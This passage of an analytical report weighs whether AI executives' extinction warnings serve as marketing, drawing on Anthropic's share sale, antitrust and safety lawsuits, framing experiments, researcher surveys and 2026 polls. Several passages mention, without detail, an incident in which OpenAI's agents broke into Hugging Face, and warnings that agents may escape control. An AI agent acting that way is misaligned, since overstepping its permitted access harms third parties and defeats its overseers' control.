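Investors paid about the same for each dollar of sales before and after the September warnings, so sales growth could account for nearly all of the increase. But revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter than in the second, and investors usually pay less for each dollar of sales when growth slows. The warnings or something else might have kept the price up.

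A better comparison would measure how Anthropic's value changed in the hours after a warning. Anthropic had no listed shares in September, but people were betting on what it would be worth after its first day of trading. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* recorded these odds on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. Mowshowitz used prediction markets similarly in October, when they implied that disappointing revenue figures had reduced Anthropic's value by about 4%.

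Researchers would also have to subtract whatever was happening to similar companies:

effect of the warning ≈ change in Anthropic's value − change expected from the rest of the market

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's implied value fell 3% the day after a warning, and that it normally falls 2% when other AI companies fall as much as they did that day. The warning's estimated effect would be a 1% loss. Other news may have arrived at the same time, so researchers would need to average over many warnings, which daily trading in the shares now makes possible.

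Even this method would miss an effect that built up slowly. Researchers could also run an experiment with professional investors, removing the passages on catastrophe from half the copies of a prospectus and comparing the bids.

### Warnings in court

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

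American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit production, because such agreements can leave customers with higher prices or worse products. Companies may make the same decision separately, so the subscribers have to show that there was an agreement. Four laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, which helps the subscribers' case, but endorsing an essay is much less than agreeing on how much to slow down or when. The executives also disagreed about much of Amodei's plan.

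Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) later found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

On 12 November, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits wanted the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten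 humanity.

An executive's warning is useful to a plaintiff because it suggests that the company knew about a danger and went ahead anyway. It is much weaker evidence that the danger is real, since a chief executive's estimate of the chance of extinction is an opinion about something that has never happened. The nonprofits also need the court to take the warnings seriously. If a judge agreed with Marx that companies issue warnings to make money, the warnings would be poor evidence of danger, though perhaps better evidence of deceptive advertising.

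Supporting a coordinated slowdown exposed companies to the September lawsuit. Mark Zuckerberg had rejected one, and Meta was not among the defendants. He had also dismissed fears of an AI takeover, but that did not protect Meta in November, when the nonprofits sued it over the danger itself.

Warnings could also matter in suits over actual harm, because a company that has spent years warning that AI agents may escape control will find it hard to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

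### What the costs imply about motive

Whether a warning was meant as promotion depends on what the speaker expected when giving it, so lawsuits that surprised the companies are not evidence against promotional intent. But Amodei did expect antitrust trouble, since he had asked for a waiver, and by October Anthropic was telling investors that its safety views could provoke a backlash. He was evidently willing to run those risks, because he published his second essay on slowing down in late November, after both suits had begun.

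However, a company could accept such legal risks for purely commercial reasons. Raising the price of an $81 billion offering by one per cent would bring in about $800 million, which would pay for a great deal of litigation. Lawsuits would therefore not deter executives who thought that fear of AI raised the price even slightly, while any who thought it lowered the price were giving up far more than legal fees by speaking. The legal costs are weaker evidence of motive than the effect on investors would be, and nobody has measured that effect.

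The tone of the prospectus is better evidence. Investors were its main readers, so a company that believed fear raised the share price should have used its most frightening language there. Anthropic described the danger more mildly than Hubinger and Amodei had described it to the public, but made strong claims about what its models could do. This suggests that the company, or the banks and lawyers advising it, thought the models' capabilities would appeal to investors more than the threat of extinction.

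The lawyers may have softened the language only to reduce the risk of being sued. The earlier drafts could help show what happened. AllMind notes that a company must publish every confidential draft of its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anyone can therefore compare the June draft, which Anthropic submitted before Coxon resigned and Amodei asked for a slowdown, with the version investors read in the autumn. If Anthropic softened the warnings as the sale approached, that would count against the idea that it was using fear to sell shares.

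## What studies of news coverage, experiments and polls show

Share sales and lawsuits provide some evidence of what executives wanted from their warnings but little evidence of how the public responds, which researchers and pollsters have studied directly. The best experiments suggest that reading about extinction does not make people less worried about the harm AI is already doing. There is much less evidence on whether a warning makes people think a product is more capable or worth more money. In polls from 2026, many Americans feared AI and most distrusted the people running AI companies, yet few named AI as one of their main political concerns.

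### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics such as Ryan Calo had argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

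Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about catastrophic risks from AI, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the stories would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing catastrophes, present-day harms or benefits, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction stories changed the average answer.

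| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
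| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale is modest, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people raising their answer by one point and the rest not changing theirs.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four would typically look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the stories had changed nobody's mind, so they corrected for the number of tests. Three results in the table remained significant, including the increases of 0.28 and 0.25 in AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe. The third is the February increase of 0.18 for present harms, where the distraction argument predicts a decrease.

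The best evidence for distraction comes from the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the effect could still exist only in Britain.

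Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that people were much more worried about present risks. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objected that thinking something less likely is different from being less worried about it. Participants also gave catastrophes and present harms similar scores for impact, even though extinction would be far worse than misinformation. The scale may explain this, since someone who gives misinformation 8 out of 10 can score extinction at most two points higher.

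One question was also poorly worded. To measure capability, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes what AI will do with what it could do. They noticed this after the first experiment and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second. The experiments also tested only the effect of reading a few headlines once. People who have read about extinction every week for three years may react differently.

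### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Readers who rate their worries on a scale can report more concern about extinction without reporting less about discrimination. Newspapers, foundations and legislatures, however, have to divide limited space, money and time among issues. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction among individuals, but notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

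Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay on AI as a normal technology, changed his mind about both kinds of distraction. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he wrote that he had been wrong about individual opinion, and that he also did not think groups lobbying for different AI policies had drawn attention from one another. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The blog post itself argues that disputes over AI ethics have, if anything, hurt AI safety efforts by making some officials hostile to the word "safety."

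Narayanan's opinion deserves some weight because he was giving up an argument he had used himself, but it is not a measurement. Researchers could test the institutional version of the distraction argument by counting grants, hearings and bills on present harms and on extinction risk over several years. The argument would gain support if the counts for present harms fell whenever those for extinction risk rose, while total spending and time stayed about the same.

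Similar counts could test whether news coverage passes claims back and forth between people who promote AI and people who warn about it. Hoes and Gilardi write that alarmist coverage of AI often uses themes of existential risk, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins. This is consistent with hype and concern reinforcing each other, but whether they do also depends on where reporters got their claims and whether they paired dangers with promises.

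A good count would start with a random sample of articles. The headlines about GPT-2 in 2019 and about Anthropic's "global freeze" in 2026 show that editors sometimes make a warning sound stronger, but critics remember those headlines because they were extreme. Two people could read each article separately and record who made the main claim about AI's power, whether anyone outside the company had tested it, and whether the article mentioned both a benefit and a danger. If most claims came untested from companies, and the same claims supported both the promises and the warnings, journalists would be responsible for much of the reinforcement between hype and concern. If stories about danger relied mainly on outside researchers or documented incidents, the companies' role would be smaller than critics think.

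### Two surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of experts attract a lot of coverage. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that its first survey of AI researchers, in 2016, became the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017. In January 2024, newspapers ran headlines saying that researchers in another AI Impacts survey saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A team at University College London later asked researchers a different question and found that only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

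AI Impacts had asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Half of the 2,778 respondents answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The London team asked, "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reported on 3,718 of these answers. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

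These results are compatible. If 100 researchers all thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe but worried more about criminals using AI, their median answer in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%, yet none of them would mention extinction in the London survey. Karanam's headline overstates the result by saying the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about existential risk. People can be concerned about something that is second on their list.

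Still, the low figure is surprising if researchers believe the 5%. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction alone means 400 million expected deaths. Someone who gave that estimate and worried about dangers in proportion to expected deaths would probably put extinction first, but few did. Perhaps many people who answer "5%" mean only that something is unlikely but possible. Or they may worry most about what they expect to see in their own work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risk carefully.

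Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited, and he declined because he thought many of the questions assumed a pessimistic point of view. Some told respondents to suppose that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Answers to those questions are conditional, so anyone who wants an overall probability has to multiply:

chance of catastrophe from such a machine = chance that someone builds it × chance of catastrophe if they do

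For example, a researcher who thinks there is a 60% chance that the machine will exist, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, should put the overall chance at 6%. A headline that gave the 10% figure as the overall chance would overstate the researcher's estimate.

Only about 14% of the people AI Impacts invited took part, and those who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer. When a sceptic like Dietterich refuses, the sample also becomes less sceptical. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that campaign on existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting it.

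The London survey may understate concern. Karanam counted "alignment and control", which had another 4.0%, separately from existential risk. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to 12%. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into several categories and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Karanam also sorted most of the answers by hand, which required many judgements about vague ones. The team surveyed researchers in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted, and they may have changed their minds since.

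More researchers named hype as their main worry (5.1%) than named existential risk. One complained that people "overhype it or else see it as an evil," which treats the promises and the fears as two forms of the same mistake. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public debate in which a few powerful voices emphasise extreme promises and extreme threats. Answers to the open question partly support this description, since most researchers evidently had more ordinary worries. But the answers cannot show that the powerful voices are wrong about the danger, and Karanam did not claim that researchers are good at predicting it.

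### Whether danger makes a product more attractive

Hoes and Gilardi showed that warnings make people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe. This is only part of what critics mean by a promotional effect, since people may think AI is dangerous without thinking it is useful. In the May experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how powerful they thought AI was, which is closer to the critics' claim, but their article focuses on distraction and does not discuss the answers. They measured 19 outcomes, but did not measure whether people were willing to buy an AI product or invest in an AI company.

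An earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, tested media items about extinction on 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants then raised their estimate of the danger. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people often give slightly different numbers when asked twice, and the study counted everyone whose estimate rose without subtracting those whose estimate fell. Like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the study measured belief in the danger, not demand for AI products.

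Limited evidence from focus groups suggests that people can believe AI is dangerous without believing in its promised benefits. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which Americans reacted to speeches for and against AI regulation. The firm found that a speech moving from present problems to catastrophic ones could win support for safety rules. The opposing speech promised dramatic improvements in health, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of its claims. If fear of AI always made its benefits more believable, people who had just heard about the dangers should have been easier to convince. However, Engagious was looking for persuasive messages in favour of regulation, so it may have written a weaker speech for the other side.

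A proper test of the promotional effect has to separate two things that company warnings usually combine, information about what a product can do and a statement that it is dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos announcement contained both. Experimenters could give one group a neutral description of a product, a second group the same description with evidence of its abilities, and a third group all of that plus a warning. They would then ask everyone to predict how the product would do on particular tasks and what they would pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the groups offered $20, $26 and $23 a month:

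effect of the whole announcement = $23 − $20 = +$3

effect of the warning itself = $23 − $26 = −$3

In this example, the announcement raises the product's value, as critics suspect, but the warning lowers it below what it would be with the evidence alone. A company that wanted only to sell should leave the warning out. If the third group had instead offered $30, the warning would have added $4, which would be the promotional effect critics describe.

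Experimenters should also vary the speaker, since the same warning may have a different effect when it comes from the maker, a competitor or an academic. They should use real money where they can, because people spend hypothetical money more freely. They would need to test households, business managers and professional investors separately.

For the general public this would be affordable. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

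people per group ≈ 16 × (typical spread of answers ÷ smallest difference worth finding)²

If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an experiment needs about 1,100 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3. Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment had about that many per group if its four groups were equal in size. Recruiting that many professional investors would be much harder, though their views matter most to the accusation that companies use fear to raise money.

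The same experiment could measure whether a failed warning makes later ones less credible. Some months later, researchers would remind half of the participants that the harm had not happened, then show everyone a new warning on a different subject. If the reminded participants believed the new warning less, the first would have damaged its credibility. Researchers could tell another group that the harm was avoided because engineers had acted on the warning, which might make that group trust the next warning more.

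### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

The share of Americans who fear that AI will destroy humanity depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll in which 3,008 registered voters said whether they thought extinction was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern about a "potential" threat to human survival. Politico had people choose a level of risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The question in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covered any technology, not only AI.

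| Poll | When in 2026 | Belief or worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

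Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about could belong to the 73% but not the 27%. Headline writers sometimes ignore this difference. Landymore (2026) based the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll, but the pollsters had asked people how big the risk was, not how frightened they were. Only 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, and the largest group of those who saw a substantial risk called it moderate.

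In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) were both concerned and distrustful. Evidently, people can fear what AI companies are building without trusting leaders such as Altman or Amodei.

Politico's pollsters asked more directly about the executives' warnings. About half of their 2,064 respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, while 26% shared some critics' view that the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. These answers are evidence about the companies' reputation, not about whether the 26% are right.

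Half the public can believe the executives while three-quarters distrust them, because people can think that an executive is sincerely afraid and still not want that executive in charge of the danger. For example, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found in May that many respondents found Elon Musk's warnings about AI persuasive, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Sincerity may even reduce trust, since someone who believes a product could kill everyone and builds it anyway can seem more alarming than a salesman who is exaggerating.

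No single poll can show whether failed warnings have made people trust executives less, but the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has a trend on a related question, whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share of Americans who said no rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. The share who felt they didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, while the share who said yes stayed at 5%, so most of the new distrust probably came from people who previously had no opinion. They might have been reacting to failed warnings, data centres, layoffs or the executives' politics.

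The focus groups suggest that executives' credibility varies by audience. In the first round, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face became public, and Engagious used that story in place of the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that catastrophic risks no longer looked like implausible fearmongering.

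This is plausible, and it would mean that evidence can persuade people when an executive's reputation cannot. But the firm also changed other parts of the speech. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. The report also does not give the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to the break-in.

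### Worry without political action

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not place AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or about one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. Most of the 6% therefore did not think extinction likely and must have cared about AI for other reasons.

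The Argument wrote in its headline that these voters "don't care," which is one explanation. Others may think that extinction is far away, that no politician can prevent it, or that the price of food is more pressing. Respondents could also choose only two issues, so they may have left out others they care about. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, though AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the year.

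*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes three reasons why extinction messages have not produced sustained public action. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a technology that keeps doubling in ability seems less urgent than it should. Finally, they can't connect extinction to anything in their own lives, whereas a parent can immediately picture a child talking to a chatbot.

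The researchers then tested messages on 1,063 people. According to the summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a policy group that helped write the paper, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The test suggests what might mobilise people, but wanting to act after reading a message is easier than going to a meeting. The paper came out in November 2025, so it cannot reflect any change after the break-in at Hugging Face or Jacob Coxon's resignation.

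Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about everyday harms because they think this will build political demand for measures that reduce AI risks in general. The speech that worked best for Engagious likewise started with jobs, data centres and children and ended with threats to humanity. This complicates the distraction argument, because it gives people who worry about catastrophe a practical reason to draw attention to present harms, even if those harms aren't what worries them most. These findings also suggest that a company trying to win favourable rules by frightening voters about extinction would be using one of the weakest messages available, although it might still persuade a few legislators.

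### A widening political gap

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Executives' warnings reached both groups, so they alone cannot explain why only one group changed. Liberals may have believed the executives more, as they did in the focus groups. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may also have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. Both explanations fit the numbers, and both could be true.

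The gap is smaller or absent in other surveys. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on concern about AI, but it measured overall concern across many issues, which could hide a difference over extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that worries about AI crossed party lines, with 64% of Americans saying development was too fast.

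People who agree that AI is moving too fast can still disagree about what to do. When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose a pause and 31% wanted to continue. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, including a slowdown, only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner for a pause and a company that proposes a slower pace can each cite a poll that seems to support them.

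### Reading causes from polls

Journalists often explain a poll result with whatever has been in the news. In May, Axios (2026) wrote that AI executives' own predictions of disruption to jobs were "fueling Americans' apprehension." That may be true, but the article also listed data centres, energy costs, misuse of AI and government overreach as causes, and one poll cannot show how much each contributed. Landymore wrote in September that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying." Politico's pollsters had begun work the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, but people had also had two months to hear about the Hugging Face break-in. The poll measured opinion that week, but without results for the same question from before the warnings, it cannot show what changed people's minds.

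The Quinnipiac University Poll did repeat one question. In September, 53% of people thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, despite the break-in and the most widely read warnings so far. The question is about daily life, so people could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. But the result suggests that the alarm had not spread to their opinion of AI in general.

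Public attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Bentley University and Gallup, 2026). That year was full of warnings about AI, so the decline counts against the idea that warnings work as advertising by making AI popular. Fear may still make AI seem powerful, because people can dislike a technology and still expect it to take over their industry.

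Pollsters could use experiments within their surveys to test whether a speaker's position makes a warning more or less believable. They could show everyone the same warning, tell only a randomly chosen half that it came from the head of an AI company, and compare how many people in each half believed it. By repeating this every few months, they could also see whether executives were losing credibility.
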